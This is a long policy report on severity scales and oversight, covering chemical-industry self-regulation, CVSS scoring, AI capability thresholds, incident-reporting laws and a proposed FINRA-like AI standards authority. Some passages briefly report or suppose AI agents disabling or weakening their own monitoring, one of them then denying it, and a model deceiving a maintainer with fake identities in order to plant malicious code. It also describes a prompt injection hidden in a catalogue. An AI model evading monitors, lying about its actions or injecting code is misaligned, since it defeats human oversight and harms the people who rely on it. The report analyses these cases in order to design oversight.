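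Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for a better way to account for the differences between companies that joined and those that did not. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway, but pollution at its plant in Louisiana does not change as a direct result. They could therefore compare plants whose owners had such reasons to join with similar plants whose owners did not. The results would be misleading if Dow also used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

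This working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no significant difference in toxic air pollution per employee between members' plants and others. The plausible range ran from 2% less pollution at members' plants to 12% more. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across that sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

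The difference between the two versions suggests that the size of the effect depends a lot on the data and method. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox. It is fairly safe to conclude that joining Responsible Care, without inspection or penalties, did not make companies cut toxic emissions faster than similar companies outside it. It is much less certain that joining made them worse.

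### Accidents: a better result

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that members had fewer serious accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again allowing for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. They counted only accidents that companies had to report to the workplace safety regulator, which were those that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*).

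A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would save about $180 million a year. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit from membership in a later period, 1995 to 2010. This may be because members made their gains early or because other companies caught up.

Self-interest may explain why accidents fell but pollution did not. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas people living nearby bear much of the harm from pollution. A company that learns how to prevent explosions has good reason to do so even if nobody checks. AI companies may likewise need little outside pressure to stop their agents from deleting company code, but more pressure to prevent harm that is likely to fall on people outside the company.

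### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass, and they have to renew their certification every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested the effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants. If both groups cut emissions by 20%, the estimated effect would be zero. The study found no detectable effect on average.

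Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used records from 1,136 plants over the same years and similarly found no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

These results count against relying on outside audits alone. But the auditors certified management practices, and a company can track its emissions well without reducing them. Government regulation had also caught up with much of the programme by 2002, which left certification less to add. An AI company could similarly pass an audit of its incident procedures while its models kept deceiving users, so auditors would need to test the models too.

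The American Chemistry Council now advertises that its members' rate of worker safety incidents is almost three times better than the chemical industry's overall (American Chemistry Council). This comparison does not show what the programme achieved, because members differed from other companies to begin with.

### Associations that do expel members

The studies of Responsible Care do not show whether a stricter body would do better. INPO is stricter, but the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, is a closer comparison. It made outside checks compulsory in the 1990s and ended the membership of three companies that refused a check of their written policies and nine more that refused an on-site audit.

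The distributors accepted this because their suppliers, the chemical manufacturers, were already inspecting them. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a distributor with many suppliers faced many different inspections, so one shared audit was less trouble. Nash observes that companies find it easier to police their business partners than each other, since they can take their business elsewhere. Large customers of AI companies, such as banks and hospitals, could use the same power by buying only from developers that pass an outside audit.

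When Nash wrote, nobody had tested whether the distributors' stricter rules reduced pollution. Such a test needs comparable figures from members and non-members, and US law made these available for toxic chemicals. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies do not yet publish similar figures, such as how many times per million tasks their agents got past a safeguard. A new joint safety body could ask members to record this before its rules take effect, so that researchers could at least compare the years before and after.

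## Severity scores for software flaws and for AI incidents

Competing software vendors have for two decades rated the severity of security flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI companies have no common scale yet. They and governments have begun to write their own, but they do not yet agree on what to measure.

### One score for many vendors

In the early 2000s, organisations rated software flaws differently. Microsoft used four words, from "low" to "critical", while the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of flaws, used a number from 0 to 180. A bank running software from ten vendors could not easily tell which of the week's flaws was the worst. A council that advised the US government on protecting vital services drew up a common score, and in 2005 it chose the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to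 maintain the score. FIRST is an association of teams that deal with computer break-ins at companies, universities and government agencies.

A working group within FIRST maintains the score. Its members include vendors with their own products to protect, such as the software company Red Hat. The group writes the questions and the guidance for answering them, but leaves the rating to others. This probably helped competitors cooperate, since nobody had to let a rival grade their product. It also means that many flaws have two official-looking scores, one from the vendor and one from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

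Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, according to NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. Critics had complained that the previous version, 3.1, used too coarse a scale and neglected human safety and industrial equipment, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). Version 4.0 removed a confusing question called "scope" and refined the one about user interaction, SC Magazine reported. Raters now judge damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. FIRST also replaced the simple formula for calculating scores with a ranking of 270 classes of flaw, based on experts' comparisons of typical flaws.

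Raters can now add extra facts about a flaw, such as whether it could injure someone, but *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, states that these facts do not change the score. A vendor can therefore warn that a flaw in an insulin pump might hurt patients without raising the flaw's score. A hospital that uses the pump can raise the score for its own purposes.

### Scoring one flaw

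Version 3.1 is the version that most research on CVSS has tested, and its arithmetic fits on a page. Suppose a flaw in a hospital's booking system lets anyone on the internet take it over completely. A rater answers eight questions, and seven of the answers have a number attached:

| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can someone attack? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
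| Attack complexity: does it need special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: does the attacker need a login? | No | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must somebody else do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope: can the damage spread beyond the flawed system's own security boundary? | No | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality: how much secret data could leak? | High impact | 0.56 |
| Integrity: how much data could the attacker change? | High impact | 0.56 |
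| Availability: how far could the attacker shut it down? | High impact | 0.56 |

The score is the sum of two parts:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The total is 9.76, which the system rounds up to 9.8. This makes the flaw critical, the rating for scores of 9.0 and above. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

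Suppose a second rater notices that the attacker needs an ordinary patient's login. The number for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and exploitability falls to 2.84. The total is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, so the flaw is rated high instead of critical. A 2019 US order gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems on the internet and 30 days to fix high ones, so this one answer could double the time that a flaw stayed open.

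The scope question can move the score the other way. If the flaw needs a login but also endangers systems beyond the booking system, it scores 9.9. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a real flaw from December 2025 that one organisation scored at 9.9 and the national database at 8.8. A disagreement about scope alone would produce exactly this gap. By March 2026 the flaw was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

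### How often raters disagree

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who score software flaws with CVSS. Each person rated four flaws or weaknesses from written descriptions. The researchers chose common types and focused on questions that experts had said cause disagreement.

Raters had the most trouble with scope, which is whether the damage could spread beyond the flawed system. On all five flaws for which the study examined scope, about 60% of raters said that the damage would stay within the system and 40% said that it could spread. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The agreement coefficient was below 0.1 for each flaw, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means random answers.

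Raters disagreed even on the seemingly simple question of whether an attack requires user interaction. In one kind of attack, someone plants malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when anybody opens the page. FIRST's guidance counts opening the page as user interaction because the victim has to visit it. Only 58% of raters agreed, although most said the description was clear. In the booking-system example, answering that user interaction is required would also lower the score from 9.8 to 8.8.

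Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original cases again, and 68% of them put at least one case in a different severity band. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings changed. These figures probably overstate how unstable CVSS scores are in general. The researchers had deliberately picked two flaws on which people disagreed, and the other two cases were missing precautions rather than flaws that an attacker could use directly. Still, the cases had not changed, so differences in evidence or commercial interest cannot easily explain the different ratings.

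Years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. A typical assessment took five minutes. One participant admitted choosing an answer because it lowered the score to what felt right. A joint safety body could make this harder by asking raters to lock in their answers before seeing the total.

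*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared published scores for about 44,000 flaws that both the national database and another organisation, often the vendor, had rated under version 3.1. The two scores differed for about 61% of the flaws. The paper also identified 159 groups of flaws to which Microsoft had given the same description, type of weakness and product. In 75 of these groups, Microsoft had answered the CVSS questions differently for different flaws. Some of these flaws may really have differed, because vendors often reuse a standard description.

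The study by Zhang and colleagues gives little evidence that vendors score flaws in their own products lower or higher than the database does. The researchers report that vendors who disagree with the database tend to score flaws 1.2 points higher, but this figure comes from a regression that compares vendors with other kinds of organisation, not directly with the database. Adding the model's baseline of about −1.5 points puts vendors roughly level with the database.

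The researchers showed their results to the database's staff, six other organisations and the FIRST working group. Some differences in scores were legitimate. For example, a company that ships software with an extra protection switched on may correctly rate a flaw as less serious than the original developer does. But the database's analysts said they may assume the worst when a description leaves out key facts. Divergence has fallen since 2025, and the working group, which had already held several meetings about what counts as user interaction, is adding explanations of scoring differences to its guidance. An AI safety body should expect to keep clarifying how to apply its scale for as long as the scale is in use.

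Neither study shows whether version 4.0 has solved the problem, because both tested version 3.1.

### Why severity is a poor guide to what to fix first

FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and not risk. A critical flaw may be in a program that nobody attacks, while criminals use a medium-severity one every day. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will use a flaw in an attack within the next 30 days.

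Martinuz and Ceravolo compared the two on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. They assumed that a security team had time to examine only 5% of the flaws (1,919), chosen 30 days after publication. Over the next 180 days, the US government added 40 of the 38,368 to its list of flaws that attackers had used. The team would have caught five of the 40 by choosing on severity, 16 by choosing on predicted attacks, and two on average by choosing at random.

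Ties were part of the problem. So many flaws scored 9.8, like the one in the booking system, that the researchers could not choose among them by severity alone. They filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on their list by taking the tied flaws that were published first. With the luckiest choice among the ties, the list would have caught nine.

A smaller sample from early 2026 was inconclusive. The severity list included four of the 11 flaws and the prediction list included three, but breaking ties differently could have reversed that order. In the larger sample, prediction did better than severity but still missed more than half of the flaws, since 21 of the 40 were on neither list. The government's list also records only known attacks and does not show how much damage they did.

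*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted severity and likelihood scores into bands and found a kappa of 0.00 between them, which means no agreement beyond chance. That is less alarming than it would be for two raters answering the same question, because severity and likelihood are different things. But it does show that one score is a poor substitute for the other.

Another system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, gives a decision instead of a score. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that its users consider how likely an attack is, how bad it would be, whether attacks are already happening and how exposed the affected system is. Their answers lead to a category of action, and the categories depend on who is using the system. A hospital and a software vendor can therefore agree on the facts about a flaw and properly reach different decisions.

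AI companies could separate severity from the decision in the same way, but they will find it harder to add likelihood. EPSS is trained on a long record of attacks on software. Nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused by deceptive AI agents, so a score for their likelihood would mostly be opinion.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

Frontier AI companies apply thresholds to what a model can do, usually before anything has gone wrong. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. The thresholds below come from three of those policies, in the 2025 versions that METR used. All three companies have since revised them.

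| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploy it |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Add to expected harm on a severe scale, in set scenarios |

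All three definitions describe an amateur who becomes dangerous with a model's help, but the companies could still rate the same evidence differently. Suppose a trial finds that biology graduates are twice as likely to grow a dangerous virus when they use the model, but the model does not help them spread it. This probably meets OpenAI's definition, because creating the threat is enough, but it might not meet Anthropic's, which also requires deployment.

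Google DeepMind's evaluators would have to estimate expected harm. If the model raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, expected deaths would rise from one a year to three. One evaluator might call this severe because 10,000 people could die, while another, thinking about risk rather than severity, might call it modest because it adds only two expected deaths a year.

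OpenAI's definition also compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If each new model were instead compared with the previous year's, models could become much more helpful through a series of small increases without any of them crossing the threshold.

In practice, how companies handle uncertainty has mattered as much as how they word their definitions. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with an agent in ChatGPT. A company that waited for proof could have given the same models a lower rating under the same definitions.

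Companies may also respond differently to a higher level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI released GPT-5 under its High level for biological and chemical risks, with training to refuse dangerous requests, real-time conversation filters, and penalties for users' accounts. The same assessment notes that Google DeepMind's framework does not specify the security measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially. So even if two companies placed their models at equivalent levels, customers could not assume that the models were equally well protected.

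The companies are still changing their levels. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains alongside the existing critical ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control as well as for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Of these risks, loss of control is closest to the alignment problems that a joint safety body would discuss. It is harder to test than biology, where evaluators can count how many steps of a laboratory task a volunteer completes.

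### What the law counts as an incident

Laws that require companies to report incidents need a threshold for how serious an incident must be. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report a "serious incident", and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to do the same.

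| | California: critical safety incident | EU: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model | Death or serious harm to health |
| Large-scale harm | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment |
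| Rights | Not covered | Breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights |
| Deception without harm | Covered if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not covered as such |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident |

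A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents seem to reflect urgency rather than severity, although the Future of Life Institute describes them as depending on severity. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Few people would rate a cybersecurity breach as worse than a death, but a power cut or a stolen model can do further damage within days. After the first report, companies must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

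The two definitions would cover different events. Suppose a hiring model unlawfully rejects thousands of disabled applicants. This could be a serious incident in Europe, but California would not require a report because nobody has died and no catastrophe has followed. Suppose instead that a company's internal agent secretly disables the monitor meant to stop it from copying itself, and staff notice the next morning. California might require a report because of what the deception shows about the model, even though the agent did no harm. The company could argue that the event is not reportable under the EU's list.

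California's clause on deception is unusual because it covers a near miss. It is also hard to apply, because staff have to decide whether the model used "deceptive techniques" and then whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Raters who score software flaws disagree even about whether opening a web page counts as user interaction, so staff are likely to disagree about these questions too.

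*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes how to sort incident reports as one of the choices California still has to make well. It also recommends that the state make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Other US states, including New York and Illinois, have since followed California's approach.

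Companies have started to use the legal terms in their own rules. OpenAI's governance framework includes a procedure for critical safety incidents, from detection and triage to external reporting. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks based mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53. METR warned that following the template would not necessarily reduce risks to an acceptable level. If many companies use the same legal terms, they may at least start to count the same events.

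Britain has no equivalent duty. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. The first gap listed is the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks.

### Proposals for a common AI scale

The OECD, which helped to create the nuclear event scale, has proposed shared terms for AI incidents and near misses. An event that causes harm is an AI incident, a serious AI incident or, if it overwhelms a community's ability to cope, an AI disaster. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard or a serious AI hazard. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an event. Because near misses have their own terms, they aren't placed below almost any real accident, as they are on the nuclear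 scale. But raters would still have to agree on what was plausible.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has extended CVSS to AI agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5 of this AI Vulnerability Scoring System to rate 48 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents pay for things. A rater starts with the ordinary CVSS score and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten features, such as autonomy, memory, use of tools and the ability to modify itself. The ten numbers add up to an agent score from 0 to 10:

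AI score = (CVSS score + agent score) / 2 × maturity × mitigation

*Maturity* is lower when an attack has worked only in a demonstration. *Mitigation* is lower when safeguards reduce the danger.

In one of the threats, a seller hides instructions in a product catalogue to change what a customer's agent agrees to buy. Its CVSS score is 8.3 and its agent score is 6.5. The maturity factor is 0.97 because the attack is only a demonstration, and the mitigation factor is 1 because the researchers assumed no safeguards. The result is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1, or 7.2, which is rated high. Eight of the 48 threats scored high in at least one set-up.

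OWASP meant the agent score to amplify the danger, but the formula averages it with the CVSS score, which can raise the result only if the agent score is the higher of the two. Suppose the critical flaw in the booking system, with its CVSS score of 9.8, appeared in a simple agent that scored 2. The AI score would be 5.7, or medium, although the attacker could still take over the whole system. A better rule might start from the CVSS score and let the agent's features only add to it.

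A deeper problem is that CVSS scores are based on how an attacker could exploit a flaw, whereas an agent may lie about its work without being attacked. The ten features describe the kind of agent rather than how badly it behaved, so two agents with the same tools and autonomy would get the same agent score even if one confessed a mistake and the other covered it up.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how closely two assessors agreed when they used written criteria to grade the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 60% of cases and were within one level in 97%. Weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the researchers penalised large differences. Many disagreements arose when a document described a safeguard but nothing showed that it was switched on. The assessors settled unclear cases by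 giving the lower grade. An AI safety body could adopt that rule for safeguards, since it gives companies a reason to produce proof.

This was a small study of controls, not incidents. A one-level difference also matters more when a threshold lies between the two levels.

The Frontier Model Forum's public documents don't include a severity scale for jailbreaks. Such a scale should be comparatively easy to write because companies can all test the same prompt. Suppose one prompt always gets instructions for picking a lock, and another gets part of a recipe for nerve gas once in 50 attempts. Raters could separately record how dangerous the answers are and how reliably each prompt works. Companies would then know to test the second prompt many times before deciding that their own model resists it.

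The most ambitious proposal would have US agencies set the scale instead of the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that developers write their own rules. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI within six months, along with the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the hazard levels.

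The paper models its scale on the Energy Department's system for nuclear facilities and the four biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear system has three categories, which depend on whether an uncontrolled release could do significant harm beyond the site, only within it, or only close to the source. Each biosafety level has its own equipment and procedures. Both systems rate the danger of the material first and then prescribe the protection, so on a scale built this way, an AI company could not use its confidence in its own safeguards to argue for a lower hazard level.

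But the paper does not define any of the AI levels or say how many there should be. Nuclear engineers can weigh the material in a building and look up the limit for each category. For a model, the agencies would have to choose tests, and a model that detects a test could appear less hazardous than it is. Companies would also still need a second scale for incidents, because a model's hazard level does not determine how serious an incident is. Even a weak model can delete a hospital's records.

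### An illustration with two legal definitions

The Californian and EU definitions can be applied, as an illustration, to the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. This illustration is not a legal opinion and does not address whether either set of rules covers a test in Britain.

The attack was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody was hurt and there was no catastrophe. The clause on deception does not apply either, because it concerns a model that deceives its own developer to escape control. Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive the project's maintainer, who had no connection to Anthropic.

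It was probably not a serious incident under the EU code either, since the maintainer rejected the code and the institute found no real-world harm. The main doubt is whether an attempted attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. If it does, the five-day deadline would apply.

If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had shut down several hospitals beyond repair, Europe would have required the developer to report the incident within two days. California would have required a report only if somebody had been injured or the damage had been catastrophic.

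The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring come closer to California's definition, because one of them also denied doing so and neither case came from a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI would have to report either case only if the case showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

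## The 2026 plans for a standards authority and the White House accord

When an AI agent misbehaves, its developer is usually the first to judge how serious the problem is, and often the only one. Two plans from 2026 could give outsiders more say. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are working on a joint standards body, reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Separately, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump in September.

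### From Hassabis's essay to a plan without the government

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some models under agreements with developers that let it evaluate them before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In the summer, officials who feared new cyberattacks also improvised rules, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

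On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something more permanent. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. It would work in stages:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
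2. Frontier Labs voluntarily hand over new models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. The tests cover hacking and biological threats, and could also look for agents that deceive people or try to get round their safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
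5. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. He wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on its board, and federal oversight of the body.

Demis Hassabis told Axios that he was optimistic about his talks with the administration and hoped the body could start before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised the idea.

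Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then discussed a standards body in private, starting before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Amodei also called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Three days later OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported.

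The companies had wanted the government involved, and the White House had drafted an executive order to set up a public-private body. Reports differ on why the order stalled. Stan writes that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both explanations could be true, since the two men may have influenced officials. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

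On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

### What the companies have confirmed

Most details of the plan come from people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| There should be a standards body like FINRA, under federal oversight | Hassabis, in his own essay |
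| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are working on such a body | OpenAI, on the record |
| It will be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, work without government oversight and start by early 2027 | Unnamed people who spoke to The Information |
| The White House drafted an executive order, which stalled | Unnamed people |
| Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, is a candidate for chief executive | Unnamed people |

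Many news sites carried the story, but they mostly retold The Information's report, so they don't confirm it independently. They also differ on small points. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Krishnan about the job, while 李 writes that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list.

The other names on that list include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the industry or its auditors. Paul Christiano advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might one day seek the authority's approval as an auditor.

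The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026.

### What the authority would do, and what nobody has settled

The authority would write safety and security standards for companies that build the most advanced models. The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. Its reported tasks are to:

- support testing by outsiders before a company releases a model
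- write rules for how companies report safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices
- decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs

A common rule for reporting incidents would matter most for agreeing on severity, because it would have to define which incidents must be reported. OpenAI and Anthropic could then no longer use different private criteria to decide what to disclose, at least to the authority.

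The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models. Fixed and moving thresholds both have drawbacks. Suppose the best model scores 60 on a hacking test in January, and the authority reviews every model that scores 50 or more. By December the best model scores 80. If the authority raises the threshold to 70, a new model that scores 55 would not be reviewed, although it is better at hacking than some models that needed a review in January. If the threshold stays at 50, the authority may have to review dozens of models.

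The Frontier Model Forum's definition sets a moving threshold, because it compares a model with others in wide use. Such a threshold can be used to identify the leading models, but a body that cares about severity needs to identify the models that can do a given amount of harm. For that it needs a fixed threshold for each danger, which it should raise only when defences have improved.

李 reports that the first assessments will probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Leaving them out at the start would make agreement easier, since Zuckerberg has questioned new AI rules. But nobody can recall an open model after release, so a mistake about how dangerous it is would be harder to correct than one about a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

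The working group is also discussing whether the authority should test models itself. If it did not, it would have to rely on test results from companies and their auditors, who might run different tests. Some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources for the increasingly complex tests frontier models need, and want to supplement CAISI's tests with others.

Nobody has decided how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. If both test a model and only one finds it dangerous, the company could publicise whichever result it prefers. The two could prevent this by agreeing in advance that the worse result stands until they have explained the difference. They could also divide the work by subject. CAISI could test for weapons risks, which may require secret information, while the authority tests for deception and other alignment problems.

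### How FINRA makes brokers obey

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors markets for manipulation, licenses people in the industry and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, but it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator.

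Membership is compulsory in practice. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and more than 3,000 firms belong. Suppose a broker trades in pensioners' accounts without their permission and the firm's supervisors fail to notice. The case would go roughly like this:

1. *Rules.* FINRA already has rules against unauthorised trading and poor supervision. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for public comment and has to approve most of them before they take effect.
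2. *Examination.* FINRA's examiners inspect the firm's records. They can demand documents and testimony, and anyone who refuses risks a ban from the industry.
3. *Hearing.* If the firm does not settle, a panel hears the case. It usually consists of a professional hearing officer and two people with experience in the industry.
4. *Penalty.* The panel can fine or suspend the firm and the broker, expel the firm, or bar the broker for life.
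5. *Appeal.* They can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The penalties can be large. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, for faults that included outages and misleading information.

FINRA also has written guidelines for judging how serious a breach is, which suggest a range of penalties for each type. A FINRA panel then considers, among other things, how much harm the firm did, whether it acted on purpose and whether it tried to hide the breach. The panel therefore has to consider both harm and conduct, whereas UK AISI emphasised harm and Anthropic emphasised conduct when they judged the attack by Claude Mythos 5.

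Firms must report their own serious breaches within 30 days of the day they conclude, or "reasonably should have concluded", that they broke the rules. The second phrase stops a firm from avoiding the duty by never finishing its investigation. An incident rule for AI would need something similar.

Despite these powers, FINRA has missed some very large frauds. In 2009 a committee of its board examined why FINRA had not stopped Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. By 2005 FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources. The FAA similarly failed to act on warnings before the collision near Washington.

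### Which of these powers a private authority would lack

The standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly plan would have no regulator overseeing it and no powers granted by law. Contracts could give it some of FINRA's powers, but not all.

| FINRA's power | Could a private AI authority have it? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | No, only a law can force a company to join |
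| Rules that a government regulator approves | Only if an agency agreed to review them |
| Examinations and access to documents | Yes, if members agree to this when they join |
| Fines | Yes, by contract, but a member could quit instead of paying |
| Expulsion | Yes, but the company could go on selling its models |

Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. Whatever they are, a voluntary body can't impose a penalty much larger than the cost of quitting. Suppose quitting would cost a company $200 million in lost customers and bad publicity. It might pay a $50 million fine and stay. But if the authority told it to hold back a model for three months, at a cost of $1 billion, it would save $800 million by leaving. A brokerage firm can't avoid FINRA's penalties this way, because a firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop trading for the public.

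The authority could make quitting more expensive. If banks and hospitals bought AI only from members, or insurers charged non-members more, expulsion might cost a company billions. A binding contract could also require a member to give a year's notice before leaving and to obey any rating issued during that year.

If a regulator had to approve each test, a test could be out of date before it was approved. The SEC can take up to about eight months to decide on a disputed FINRA rule, and Hassabis wants the tests for AI models to change perhaps every quarter. A regulator could avoid this delay by approving how the authority chooses its tests and thresholds, rather than each test.

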